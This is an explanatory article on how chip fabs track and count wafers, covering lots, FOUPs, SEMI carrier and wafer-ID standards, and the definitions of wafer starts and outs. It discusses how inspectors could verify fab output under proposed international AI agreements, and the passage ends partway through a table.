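# How chip fabs count wafers: lots, FOUPs, wafer starts, wafer outs, moves and capacity

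## How wafers move through a fab and why anyone would count them

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon on which a factory makes many computer chips at once. The factory, or fab (short for fabrication plant), buys blank wafers, builds layers of circuitry on them over weeks or months, and sends them to a plant that cuts them into separate chips. Advanced fabs mostly use wafers 300mm across, and many older ones use 200mm. Because the chips are still joined in wafers when they leave the fab, the industry usually measures a fab's size and output in wafers.

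"Wafers" can refer to several different counts, though. A fab can report how many wafers it started in a month, how many it finished, how many it could process with the machines it has, or how many processing steps it completed in a day. It bases these totals on records of groups of wafers and the boxes they travel in. Two companies can use the same phrase for different counts. This matters a great deal to anyone who has to check a declared total, and several proposals for international agreements on AI would require such checks.

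### From the supplier's box to the shipping dock

300mm wafers arrive from a silicon supplier in plastic shipping boxes that hold up to 25 each. The fab moves them into a FOUP (front-opening unified pod), a sealed carrier that also holds up to 25 wafers and keeps dust off them between machines. From then on, people hardly handle the wafers. In a modern fab, vehicles on rails under the ceiling carry the FOUP from one machine to the next.

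The fab also assigns the wafer to a lot, a group of usually up to 25 wafers that it tracks as one unit of work. A lot is a database entry and a FOUP is a plastic box, but they are easy to confuse because a full lot fills exactly one FOUP. The lot can lose wafers, split in two or change FOUPs halfway through, and the fab washes emptied FOUPs and reuses them for other wafers. Lots, FOUPs and individual wafers therefore each have their own identifiers.

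The database belongs to the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that records where each lot is, what machines have done to it and what comes next. When a FOUP reaches a machine, the MES confirms that the lot is due there and supplies the right settings. When the machine finishes, the MES logs the step and the time. These records give an inspector the most detailed account of what happened in the building, but the inspected company runs the system that produces them.

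The work goes round in a loop. One machine lays a thin film of material over the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating through a mask, a kind of stencil for light. After the coating is developed, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines clean the surface, polish it flat, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or measure the result. Then the loop starts again for the next layer. The best lithography machines cost well over $100 million each, so no fab buys a separate one for every layer, and the wafer returns to the same groups of machines dozens of times. Engineers call this re-entrant flow. A camera pointed at a lithography machine therefore counts visits rather than distinct wafers. If it counts a thousand, they could be a thousand different wafers or five hundred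 that each came by twice.

A simple chip takes several hundred steps to make, and the most advanced chips take more than a thousand. A common rule of thumb is one to two days per mask layer, or patterned layer of the chip. At a day and a half per layer, a chip with 30 layers takes 45 days and one with 80 layers takes 120. Wafers spend much of that time queueing, because wafers at different stages compete for the same machines.

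A fab's work in progress (WIP) is the wafers it has started but not yet finished, scrapped or moved out. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 100 days to process each one holds roughly 100,000 at any moment, ignoring scrap. An inspector who counted every wafer in the building would know the WIP, but could tell almost nothing from that count alone about how many wafers had left during the previous quarter.

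At the end of the route, the fab runs electrical tests, packs the wafer into a shipping box and sends it for cutting and packaging. At that point, an AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from other wafers, generally made in other companies' fabs.

### How many processors fit on a missing wafer

A standard lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33mm (858mm²) in one shot. This is the practical limit on the size of a single die, the rectangle of silicon that becomes a chip. Engineers call a die near this limit "reticle-size" (a reticle is another name for a mask). Large AI processors are close to the limit. For example, the die in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, measures about 814mm².

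A 300mm wafer has an area of about 70,700mm², and dividing by 858 gives 82. Rectangles do not tile a circle, however, so some of those 82 would hang over the edge. A standard approximation subtracts them, with d for the wafer's diameter and S for the area of the die:

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

For d = 300 and S = 858, this gives 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60. A grid of 26 by 33mm rectangles, with a 3mm rim left blank, can fit 64 whole ones, so the approximation is slightly low. Sixty is a reasonable round number before yield loss, the share of dies that fail because of defects.

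On that figure, 1,000 uncounted wafers could carry about 60,000 large processors. That many wafers fills 40 FOUPs and equals one day's starts at the fab described above. If half the dies fail, 30,000 remain. Nvidia's later Blackwell design joins two such dies in each processor, which would halve the number again, though each processor would be much more powerful.

A discrepancy small enough to pass for rounding error in a fab's monthly total could fill a data center near the limit of what satellites can find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. With no yield loss, 10,000 H100-size dies fit on about 167 wafers, or seven FOUPs. If half the dies fail, it takes fourteen FOUPs.

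This is an upper limit on the damage, not a forecast. A bare die can't be used until someone packages it with HBM, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms make that memory, while TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Diverted wafers would have to pass through the same bottlenecks, where an inspector could look for them.

### What the proposals would have inspectors check

Much of the writing on verifying AI agreements concerns chips that are already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on what large collections of chips are doing, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.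 Someone still has to establish how many chips exist, because some may not be monitored.

Koopmanschap and Barten list eight detailed proposals, of which six include some form of tracking chip production and three include inspecting fabs. They also argue that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. If they are right, the likelier problem for now is a known fab that makes more chips than it declares.

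*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) contains the most explicit early suggestion, which is to use on-site inspections to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind. Inspectors could identify the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to learn what sort of chips the fab is able to make. They could also examine sample chips partway through production. They could use the fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could make.

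An upper bound of this kind is easy to establish and hard to fake, but it can't reveal undeclared output. A fab that wants to hide chips will declare fewer wafers than it makes. Suppose a fab's machines could process at most 30,000 wafers a month, and it declares 25,000 while making 26,000. The declaration is below the bound, but it omits 1,000 wafers a month. The bound is useful where an agreement caps production and the plant physically could not exceed the cap. It can also show that a fab has claimed more output than its machines could produce.

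*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating chips at some starting point, either through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then keeping them under watch. At fabs, it suggests using inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims and is not producing or distributing chips without authorization. It adds inventory audits and rates the whole package as highly feasible in under a year. Auditors would need to know what to count, but the paper leaves the details of tracking chip production to future work.

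*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full treaty text, and its Article VI covers monitoring of chip production. Monitoring would start at fabrication, cover both logic chips and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared data center. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. The agreement's executive council could also limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The drafters think this is practical because most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three fabs support.

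Article VI leaves the monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. A closely related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, likewise puts most such details in annexes that are not fully written out. That is reasonable for a sketch of a treaty, but the count depends on the missing definitions. Fabs track wafers day to day, so applying an annual limit on chips means converting wafer counts into chip counts, using the number of dies per wafer and the yield. If a wafer carries 60 dies and 20 fail, has the fab used 60 chips of its allowance or 40? Another article of the same draft treats defective AI chips as functional until someone certifies their destruction. If that rule applied to dies on a wafer, inspectors would have to deal with every fab's ordinary scrap.

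The drafters' main precedent for watching factories is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants if the vehicles were large enough to hold a relevant missile. They concede that chips are harder to monitor, since nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does. Wafers are also small and light. A bare 300mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the 167 wafers in the calculation above weigh a little over 20 kilograms and would fit in the back of a small car.

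*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) seems to come closest to naming a unit. Under its scheme for limiting production, chipmakers would log each "wafer batch" in a tamper-proof digital ledger with a unique identifier, and regulators would compare the entries with factory output and shipping data. This is much closer to how a fab works. "Batch" presumably means a lot, but a lot of 25 wafers and a lot of three would each make one entry, so the ledger would also need the number of wafers in each lot and a rule for lots that split. Factory output data would probably come from the same MES that feeds the ledger, so the two would match even if the MES records were false. Shipping data is a better check if a carrier or customs office keeps its own copy.

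*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter approach, with a register of advanced chips and random audits of suppliers from fabs to data centers. It argues that checking every chip would be unnecessary because a frontier data center needs so many that a sample would probably reveal a diversion. This reasoning holds for chips diverted after they were registered, but a sample drawn from the register cannot include a wafer that was never registered, so an audit of the fab would have to start from the physical wafers.

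The proposals from 2026 do not settle the matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including inspection of fabs, as deployable now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It suggests using neutral third-party verifiers and sharing data in ways that don't expose trade secrets, an approach that would suit wafer counting too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) deals with data centers, where an inspector can count finished chips and read their serial numbers.

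Several of these works use nuclear safeguards as a model. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check those declarations with on-site measurements. Wafers are easier to count because they are separate objects, while much nuclear material is powder or liquid. But fabs do not all define a finished wafer the same way, whereas a kilogram of uranium is the same amount in every country.

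One promising cross-check starts with a finished chip and traces it back to its wafer. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes an industry-standard identifier that the manufacturer burns permanently into each die during wafer testing. It typically encodes the lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. A chip found in a data center could then be traced to a particular wafer, which should appear in the fab's records. Despite the post's title, nacicankaya has inferred, not documented, that TSMC keeps such records. The post urges TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them so that others could detect any later alteration.

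A fingerprint proves that nobody has changed a list since it was published, but not that the list was complete. The post treats a fraudulent original record as a rather contrived worry, which is reasonable for chips made before any government had a reason to hide them. Under an agreement that caps production, that reason would exist from the first day, and a fab could keep consistent records of lots, starts and finished wafers that left some wafers out. An outsider therefore needs to know which of the units in a fab's records can be checked against something else.

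## Identifying carriers, lots and individual wafers

An inspector could count carriers, lots or wafers in a fab. Counting carriers or lots gives only a rough idea of the number of wafers, because many lots are only partly full or share a FOUP. If every lot were full and had its own FOUP, any one count would give the other two.

Technical writing often blurs the difference between a lot and its carrier. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) treats "lots" and "FOUPs" as two names for a container of wafers, usually holding 20 or more. The glossary of *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines a lot as a group of wafers, placed in a carrier, at a certain step of the process. These definitions work well enough for planning production, but they would be a poor basis for a declaration. *Quality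 Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (2024), which concerns light sensors for a dark matter experiment, reports that LFoundry made the sensor wafers in 57 lots of approximately 25 each. That is 1,425 wafers if every lot held 25, but 1,368 if the average was 24. The 57-wafer difference matters little to physicists who test the wafers one by one, but an inspector who had only the number of lots could not tell which total was right.

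### The boxes

A FOUP has a removable front door and holds wafers flat on supports, one above another. The 25-wafer model in the manufacturer Entegris' data sheet, *A300 FOUPs*, is 426mm wide, 355mm deep and 338mm high, with 10mm between wafers. It weighs 5.4 kilograms empty and 8.2 full. An inspector with a scale could therefore tell a nearly empty FOUP from a full one, and could probably tell 24 wafers from 25 if they knew that particular box's empty weight.

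SEMI, the trade association that publishes most of the industry's technical standards, covers FOUPs in a standard called E47.1. It mostly sets maximum and minimum dimensions, so that any maker's box fits any maker's machine. Other standards cover the door mechanism and the couplings that hold the box in position. E47.1 does not cover materials or cleanliness, so an unsealed box with the right interfaces would satisfy it. SEMI now lists the standard as inactive but still considers it valid for use.

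The number of slots varies. Entegris also sells a 13-wafer FOUP with 20mm between wafers, for thin wafers and wafers bonded together. It appears to have the same outer dimensions as the 25-wafer version. The distributor Megatech lists another model that holds 26. An inspector who plans to count wafers by multiplying the number of FOUPs by 25 first needs to know which models the fab owns.

A FOUP's identifier, the carrier ID, can be a barcode label, printed characters or a radio tag that a nearby reader can both read and write. Entegris offers all three, and a separate SEMI standard, E99, covers the reader. Since the fab can rewrite a tag or move a label to another box, the ID is only as reliable as the fab's control over its tags and labels. For a more reliable ID, an inspector could attach a tamper-evident tag to the FOUP's shell.

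According to Entegris' *Realizing Bottom Line Profits from Wafer Carrier Selection*, wafers arrive in a front-opening shipping box (FOSB), travel 8 to 16 kilometers inside the fab and leave in a horizontal wafer shipper. SEMI (2008) specifies the FOSB in its M31 standard. For transport between fabs, SEMI also wrote E119, now inactive, which describes a box that holds 25 wafers in roughly the volume of a 13-wafer FOUP, so a wafer count estimated from box size could be wrong by almost a factor of two.

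### Why 25

The 25-wafer count is much older than the FOUP. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Cassette-to-cassette System* (2022) traces it to the early 1960s, when the company IMS built automatic machines for coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and developing them. The machines took wafers from a cassette of 25, and that method later became a SEMI standard.

Chipmakers reconsidered how many wafers a carrier should hold when they planned the first 300mm fabs. *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement* (Myers, 1997) reports that two consortia of chipmakers asked suppliers for both 13-slot and 25-slot carriers. The industry settled on 25. Semiconductor Digest's *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization* explains that bigger loads take up less storage space per wafer and need fewer trips by the transport system. But bigger lots also spend longer at each machine,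 because the first wafer through has to wait for the other 24 before the lot moves on.

Adusumilli and Wright (2004), in *Comparative Factory Analysis of Standard FOUP Capacities*, tested that trade-off by simulating a fab that started 18,000 wafers a month. When vehicles carried FOUPs directly between machines, the fab had 12,000 wafers in progress with 25-wafer FOUPs and 13,260 with 13-wafer FOUPs. The smaller FOUPs roughly doubled the number of lots to transport. They reduced wafers in progress only under favorable conditions, and then only slightly, from 9,215 to 9,115 with well-chosen rules for grouping lots at the machines that process several at once. These results give a fab little reason to switch from 25-wafer FOUPs.

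The same simulations show how empty FOUPs can be. Adusumilli and Wright let customers' orders range from two wafers to 50. In one of their mixes, 65% of the wafers belonged to orders of 13 or fewer. If each of those orders travels in its own FOUP, the mix averages fewer than ten wafers per 25-slot box. The mix is hypothetical. A fab that makes a few AI processors in huge numbers would surely fill its boxes better, but a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, might not if it has many small customers.

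### One box, several lots

Some lots start full and later lose wafers. *Multiple lot in one FOUP(MLiF) control and management in the 300mm Fab* (Chan, Lo and Pan, 2008) reports that lots of fewer than 25 wafers made up about 5 to 10% of WIP at the Taiwanese company Rexchip. The main causes were machine trouble and engineering experiments.

Counting FOUPs can give a misleading wafer total even if only 10% of the wafers are in small lots. If a fab has 100,000 wafers in progress, 10,000 of them might be in small lots averaging ten wafers, with each lot in its own FOUP. The full lots of 25 fill 3,600 FOUPs, and the small lots take another 1,000. An inspector who multiplied 4,600 FOUPs by 25 would get 115,000 wafers, 15% too many.

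Small lots are also slow and expensive to process, so Chan and colleagues put several of them in one FOUP. The patent *System for determining potential lot consolidation during manufacturing* likewise describes a cassette that holds one or more lots. One carrier ID can then correspond to more than one lot number, so the fab needs a record of which slots belong to which lot.

A FOUP can also hold part of a lot, either because a customer's order is too large for one box and the fab keeps it under a single lot number, or because engineers have taken a few wafers away to measure them. Fabs often give the separated wafers a new lot number, following their own splitting rules. In Adusumilli and Wright's model, an order of 50 wafers travels in four 13-slot boxes, two with 13 wafers and two with 12, which leaves two slots empty.

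Wafers also change FOUPs during production. Yang explains in *Design and Implementation of In-Process FOUP Exchange in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that some process steps require a different FOUP. Normally the wafers queue for a sorter, a machine that moves them between FOUPs. To avoid that wait, Yang designed a system in which wafers enter a processing machine from one FOUP and leave in another. In a fab that works this way, a FOUP's travel history does not reliably show the history of the wafers in it.

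### What happens when a FOUP reaches a machine

The main rules for this moment are in SEMI's E87, the Specification for Carrier Management, from 1999. It defines the messages between a machine and the "host", the factory's control software, which here can be taken as the MES. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard* describes it as universally required in 300mm fabs. PDF Solutions sells software for the standard, so it has an interest in saying so, but an inspector can reasonably expect to find E87 in any advanced plant.

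A normal arrival goes like this:

1. A vehicle sets the FOUP down on the load port, a shelf at the front of the machine.
2. A reader in the port reads the carrier ID, and the machine reports it to the MES.
3. The MES compares the ID with the box it has on its schedule. If they match, it sends a message to proceed, and if not, it cancels the carrier.
4. The port opens the door and a sensor scans the slots. The result is the slot map, a list of which slots hold a wafer. The scan also picks up wafers in abnormal positions, such as one lying across two slots.
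5. Either the MES or the machine compares this slot map with the expected one. If they match, processing can begin.

Kontron AIS's *SEMI E87* reduces the sequence to three conditions: the carrier is loaded, its ID is verified, and its slot map is verified. Fabs make these checks to avoid running a recipe on the wrong wafers, which can ruin a very expensive lot. The checks are also useful to an inspector because a sensor recounts the wafers at one machine after another.

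That count does not always reach the MES database. *Container E87 Carrier Read*, a guide from the MES software vendor Critical Manufacturing, says that either the MES or the machine can compare the measured slot map with the expected one. If the MES compares them, the machine sends it the measured map. The company's *Runtime Behavior* page describes a workflow that stores this map with the carrier's record and puts the carrier on hold if there is an error. If the machine compares them, the MES sends it the expected map in advance and does not store the measured one.

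The difference is easy to miss in an audit. With the second setup, a request to the MES for slot maps could return only what the MES expected to be in each box. Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions* shows that the routine message after a successful check by the machine includes the carrier ID, the port and a status, but no slot map. The machine sends the measured map to the MES only when it needs a decision. An inspector may have to get the actual readings from the machine.

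The carrier check has a similar gap. E87 has a setting that lets a machine bypass the ID reader. When the setting is on and the reader is broken or missing, the carrier goes straight to "ID verification OK" without its tag being read. Using the setting is no sign of cheating, because it keeps a production line going when a cheap part fails. But a log of successful verifications doesn't prove that the tags were read unless it also shows that the reader was working.

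A SEMI proposal for revising E87 indicates that a carrier's electronic record has separate fields for capacity and for the number of wafers. A FOUP holding five wafers still has a capacity of 25, so exporting the capacity field by mistake would count it as 25 wafers.

### Tracking each wafer inside the machine

Once the door is open, a robot takes the wafers out one or a few at a time. Many machines are cluster tools, which have several processing chambers and can work on wafers from two FOUPs at once. While wafers are in the machine, the FOUP at the load port holds fewer than its slot map recorded. An inspector who found 19 wafers in a FOUP mapped with 25 would need to know where the other six were.

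SEMI's E90, the Specification for Substrate Tracking, covers this stage ("substrate" is the general term for a wafer or anything else that a machine processes). The machine creates a record for each wafer and reports when the wafer leaves its slot, moves between positions inside the machine, starts and finishes processing, and reaches its destination slot. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E90* notes that the host can work out each wafer's processing state from these reports. In Critical Manufacturing's template, the reports include the lot ID, the wafer's ID, and its source and destination. The machine's record ends when the wafer leaves, and the factory system keeps the longer history.

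E87 alone could show that 25 wafers went into a machine and 25 came out. E90 can show that the machine processed 20 and skipped five. It has separate statuses for wafers that the machine processed, skipped, stopped partway through or finished with a possible fault. According to a SEMI proposal to amend E90, none of the existing statuses describes a wafer that engineers rescue by hand after an alarm and then finish processing, as they sometimes do.

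Before processing, the MES can send the machine a content map, which lists the lot and wafer ID that belong in each slot. (A slot map records only whether a wafer is there.) If the machine has a wafer reader, it compares the code on the wafer with the list. A match confirms the ID. The machine reports a mismatch or a failed reading to the MES, which can cancel the wafer or tell the machine to carry on. Many machines have no wafer reader, so the wafer IDs in their logs are unchecked copies of what the MES sent.

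Fabs can work this way because a wafer's slot is usually enough to identify it. Under the 1997 guidance that Myers describes, machines should be able to return each wafer to the same slot of the same carrier. As long as they do, the wafer in slot 7 today is the one that was there yesterday. If someone replaced it by hand, though, the slot map would stay the same, and machines without a wafer reader would still log the old wafer's ID.

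### The code on the wafer

The company that makes blank 300mm wafers usually marks them before the fab receives them. SEMI's T7 standard defines a small square-dot code, like those on parcels, for the back of the wafer. The code includes error correction, so a scanner can still read it after some damage. SEMI assumes that a laser makes the dots. Barcodesoft's *SEMI T7 Data Matrix Back Surface Marking* gives the code's size as eight rows of 32 dots, or 1 by 4mm. The message has 12 characters: eight identify the wafer, two identify the supplier and two help detect reading errors.

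Two other SEMI standards, M12 and M13, cover codes in ordinary letters and numbers that both people and machines can read. An M12 code is a serial number used to look up the wafer's record in a database. An M13 code contains some of that information itself, including the wafer's origin, its approximate electrical resistivity and the element added to make it conduct. According to *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, an appendix to the manual for a wafer reader, a 300mm wafer has the dot code on its back and may also have the 12-character text. The manual lists M12 and M13 for wafers of 200mm and smaller.

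Nguyen writes in *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers* that M12 and M13 are almost identical apart from length, at 12 and 18 characters, and that suppliers and users did not know why both existed. SEMI planned in 2020 to merge them, but it published new revisions of both in May 2023 and lists both as current. An inspector of older fabs should therefore be ready for either length.

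An outside company assigns each 300mm wafer its number before the wafer reaches the fab, and the silicon supplier should have its own list of the wafers it shipped.

A code on the back also stays readable for most of the process, because the circuits go on the front. *Methods for selectively forming identification mark on semiconductor wafer* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a TSMC patent, describes how this could work. Processing machines read the supplier's code from the back as each layer goes on. After the final protective coating, the fab marks a second code on the front, usually with different characters, and a database links the two. The wafer then goes to a packaging and testing company, which grinds the back to thin it, removing the supplier's code and leaving only the one on the front.

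From then on, the link between the finished wafer and the supplier's number exists only in the chipmaker's database. To test that link, an inspector has to read both sides of the same wafers after the front code goes on and before the grinding. A patent describes what a company might do, and TSMC's actual practice may differ between products. The inspector could also have to read the wafers earlier in processes that put wiring on the back of the wafer or bond two wafers together, since these move the thinning into the fab.

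In the older 200mm process, by contrast, Peng and colleagues describe a code on the front of the wafer, where each new layer can bury it. The fab checks whether the code is still legible, or predicts which layer will hide it, and marks the wafer again if necessary. *A close look at laser marking of silicon wafers* (Scaroni and McKee, 1997) explains that some fabs preferred to run one or more steps before marking, because a mark usually committed a wafer to one chip design or customer. An inspector in such a fab could find wafers early in the route with no lot number on them.

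Both kinds of mark sit on the back or rim of the wafer, where there are no dies, so neither remains on the product after a packaging company cuts up the wafer. From then on, each die can be traced by the identifier burned into it.

### What 40 FOUPs contain

Suppose an inspector finds 40 FOUPs in a storage area. All have 25 slots, so they could hold up to 1,000 wafers. The slot maps show 30 boxes with 25 wafers, six with 24 and four with five:

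(30 × 25) + (6 × 24) + (4 × 5) = 750 + 144 + 20 = 914

The carrier IDs would have been the same whether the room held 40 wafers or 1,000. If the fab later put 86 undeclared wafers in the empty slots, the number of carriers would not change. At about 60 large dies per wafer, those 86 wafers could hold 5,160 processors before yield loss.

The slot maps give the number of wafers, provided they are recent and the inspector trusts the sensor, but they do not show what the 914 wafers are. Some could be test wafers, and someone could have replaced a finished wafer with a blank. The inspector could detect a swap by reading the codes, and finding the same code on two wafers would show that somebody had copied a mark. Even a genuine code does not show how far a wafer has got through the process, so the inspector would need to check the MES or examine the wafer under a microscope.

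There are 40 lots if each box holds one lot, but 43 if one of the 24-wafer boxes holds four lots of six and the others hold one lot each.

| Reading | Result here | What it establishes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier ID | 40 | Which boxes are present | Tag reader at a load port or in storage; the MES supplies the expected ID |
| Slot map | 914 | How many wafers there are, and in which slots | Sensor at the load port; the MES may hold only the expected map |
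| Wafer ID | 914 different codes | Which wafers they are | Optical reader in a sorter or in some machines; elsewhere, a copy from the MES |
| Lot ID | 43 | Which wafers the fab handles as a unit | MES |

No sensor can measure a lot, so the inspector must test lot numbers indirectly. One way is to pick a lot in the MES and note which FOUP and slots it should occupy. The inspector then has a sorter read the codes on the wafers in those slots, preferably while watching the camera image, and compares the codes with the wafer IDs in the lot's record.

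## Deciding what counts as a wafer start and a wafer out

A fab's software logs hundreds of events for every wafer, spread over weeks or months. To report how many wafers it started and finished in a month, the fab picks one event near the beginning and one near the end, and counts the wafers that pass each. An inspector who doesn't know which events the fab picked may get a different total, even without miscounting.

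FabTime (2007), a newsletter from a company that sells software for tracking how long wafers take, explains that each fab has to agree on a start operation and a shipment operation, and decide whether to include electrical tests, the grinding that thins the wafer, and the testing of individual dies. The editor asked readers what their own fabs did, so presumably knew of no standard answer, and there still doesn't seem to be one. Academic work can take the meaning of wafer start and wafer output for granted. For example, *The Study of the Cycle Time Improvement by Work‐In‐Process Statistical Process Control* defines cycle time as the time between the two, which only helps a reader who knows what the fab means by each.

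Most contracts are no more precise, even though customers pay by the wafer. AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement* (2009), a contract with the company that became GlobalFoundries, defines wafer starts as wafers that "have started the manufacturing process". Micron's *Supply Agreement* (2007), which covers flash memory from a joint venture with Intel, uses "the initiation of manufacturing services". Law Insider's *Wafer Start definition*, a collection of contract clauses, also lists a wafer's first introduction to a process flow and its release to fabrication. A fab could match any of these definitions to several different entries in its database, even though they all seem to describe the same moment.

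One clause in Law Insider's *Wafer Starts definition* defines starts as the amount of new wafers "allowed into the line", which is a quota rather than an event. The same collection quotes a contract that guarantees the chip company Actel at least 150 starts a week, though Actel could presumably have used fewer.

### Where to start counting

A fab has four obvious candidates for the starting event, in this order:

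1. The stockroom issues blank wafers to the production floor.
2. The MES creates a lot and links the wafers to it.
3. The fab releases the lot to the first step, so that it joins the queue for a machine.
4. The machine completes the first step.

Suppose that on the last day of a month the stockroom issues 1,000 blank wafers. Staff put 950 of them into 38 lots. The fab releases 30 of the lots, and machines finish the first step on 20 of those by midnight. The fab has started 1,000, 950, 750 or 500 wafers that day, depending on which of these events it counts as a start.

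The wafers between the first two events are blanks with no lot number. Some will become test wafers, and the fab may reject others that arrived scratched. The lots between creation and release are ones the fab set up in advance. In Oracle's software for factories that work in lots, for instance, a job can exist before anyone releases it, so a lot record may be only a plan. Wafers between release and completion are in the queue, inside the machine or broken.

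The recorded time of each event can also be wrong. Oracle uses "Move In" for picking up a lot from the queue and starting work, and "Move Out" for completing it. FabTime reports that staff occasionally log both, one right after the other, instead of logging the Move In before processing begins. If the first step takes eight hours in a furnace, the recorded start could be eight hours late, and a lot that began on the 31st could appear in the next month's total.

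The name of the first step isn't enough to identify it either. Critical Manufacturing's *General Semiconductor Model* explains that an MES can reuse one step many times along a route, with a different label at each position. If the first step is a cleaning step that appears 30 times in the route, tallying every completion of that step would count each wafer 30 times. A declaration should therefore specify both the step and its position in the route.

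Lot creation and release exist only in the fab's own software, so they are poor choices for an inspection. An inspector can check the number of wafers issued from the stockroom against the silicon supplier's delivery records, and the number that complete the first step against the machine's log. Ideally, the inspector should ask for both counts. Over a whole month the two totals should be close, because most wafers waiting at the end of one day are processed the next. If the difference keeps growing, blank wafers are piling up somewhere or going elsewhere.

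Customers may have useful records too. One clause in Law Insider's collection let AMD cancel an order for free before the wafer start date, but made it pay some of the foundry's costs if it cancelled later. A customer with terms like those has good reason to record start dates itself.

### Wafers that don't follow the normal route

Which event counts as a wafer start matters more for wafers that skip the usual first steps. Counting these wafers at release or at completion of their first step gives the same total, except that counting at completion leaves out any still waiting for the first machine or inside it.

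| Type of wafer | Issue of blanks | Lot creation | Release or completion of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-product wafers | Counts each new blank once and misses later reuse | May count a wafer again each time it gets a new lot | Counts them only if their route includes that step |
| Engineering lots | Counts them | Counts them, unless the report filters them out | Misses experiments that begin partway along the route |
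| Part-processed wafers from another site | Misses them | Counts them as new lots | Misses them, unless the site counts from its own first step |
| Wafers that the fab banked partway through | Counts them once, in the original month | Counts them twice if they get a new lot on their return | Counts them once, in the original month |

Non-product wafers include test wafers, used to check whether a machine is working, monitor wafers, which travel with the product so engineers can measure the result, and fillers, which occupy empty positions in a furnace. Fabs often strip, polish and reuse these wafers. If a fab buys 1,000 monitor wafers and uses each one five times, it has issued 1,000 blanks but may have created lots totaling 5,000 wafers.

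There is no standard percentage to subtract. A reader asked FabTime's newsletter (2024) for the industry's usual ratio of test wafers to wafers for sale, and it had no figure. The ratio depends on the mix of processes and how advanced they are. It would be safer for an agreement to require a separate total for non-product wafers than to leave them out of a declaration, because a fab that wanted to hide AI chips could label good product wafers as "non-product" in its database. Inspectors would examine a sample of the wafers declared as non-product.

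Engineering lots carry experiments or new designs. AMD's contract with its foundry counted them as product development if AMD requested them, and as process development if the foundry made them to improve its own manufacturing. An inspector can't see that difference on the wafer. 25 wafers of a nearly finished design could carry about 1,500 large dies, some of which may work. The contract's production starts included "risk starts", which the foundry made before any customer had accepted the product, so a production start doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has bought the chips.

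The contract also multiplied development starts by a "development factor" when dividing costs, because experiments take more of the engineers' time. With a factor of two, 100 experimental wafers would count as 200 ordinary ones. The actual factor is redacted in the published contract. An inspector who takes totals from a fab's accounts should check that they are unweighted.

A fab could rarely exclude experimental wafers from its counts by leaving out certain buildings, since fabs often run experiments on the production line. FabTime discusses several ways development lots can slow the production lots around them.

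Wafers that move between sites cause double counting. Suppose one fab starts 5,000 wafers, builds the transistors and sends them to a second fab for the wiring. If the first fab counts its shipments as outs and the second counts its arrivals as starts, the company's total is 10,000 starts and 10,000 outs for 5,000 finished wafers. SEMI's *Guide for Definition and Calculation of Overall Factory Efficiency*, now inactive, avoids the problem by covering only a single integrated line, which lots may not leave and re-enter. There seems to be no common rule for wafers that leave and re-enter a line. The simplest solution is to report transfers in and out separately and count them as neither starts nor outs.

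A bank is a store of wafers that the fab has set aside to finish later. FabTime describes fabs that take lots off the production floor when demand changes and restart them afterwards. Many exclude storage time from their cycle times, which is fair for judging the production staff but can mislead an inspector who estimates starts from WIP. The fab in the earlier example starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 100 days to finish each one. If it also held 20,000 banked wafers, its WIP would be 120,000, and dividing that by 100 days would give 1,200 starts a day, which is 20% too high. The declaration needs to list banked wafers separately, with the date each lot went into storage.

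### Where to stop counting

A fab could also count a wafer as out at any of four main points: when it completes the last process step, passes the electrical acceptance test, enters finished-goods stock or leaves the building.

Suppose a new fab completes the last step on 10,000 wafers in its first month of output:

| Finishing event | Wafers out | Wafers that don't reach the next event that month |
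|---|---|---|
| Last process step | 10,000 | 300 waiting for the electrical test and 100 that failed it |
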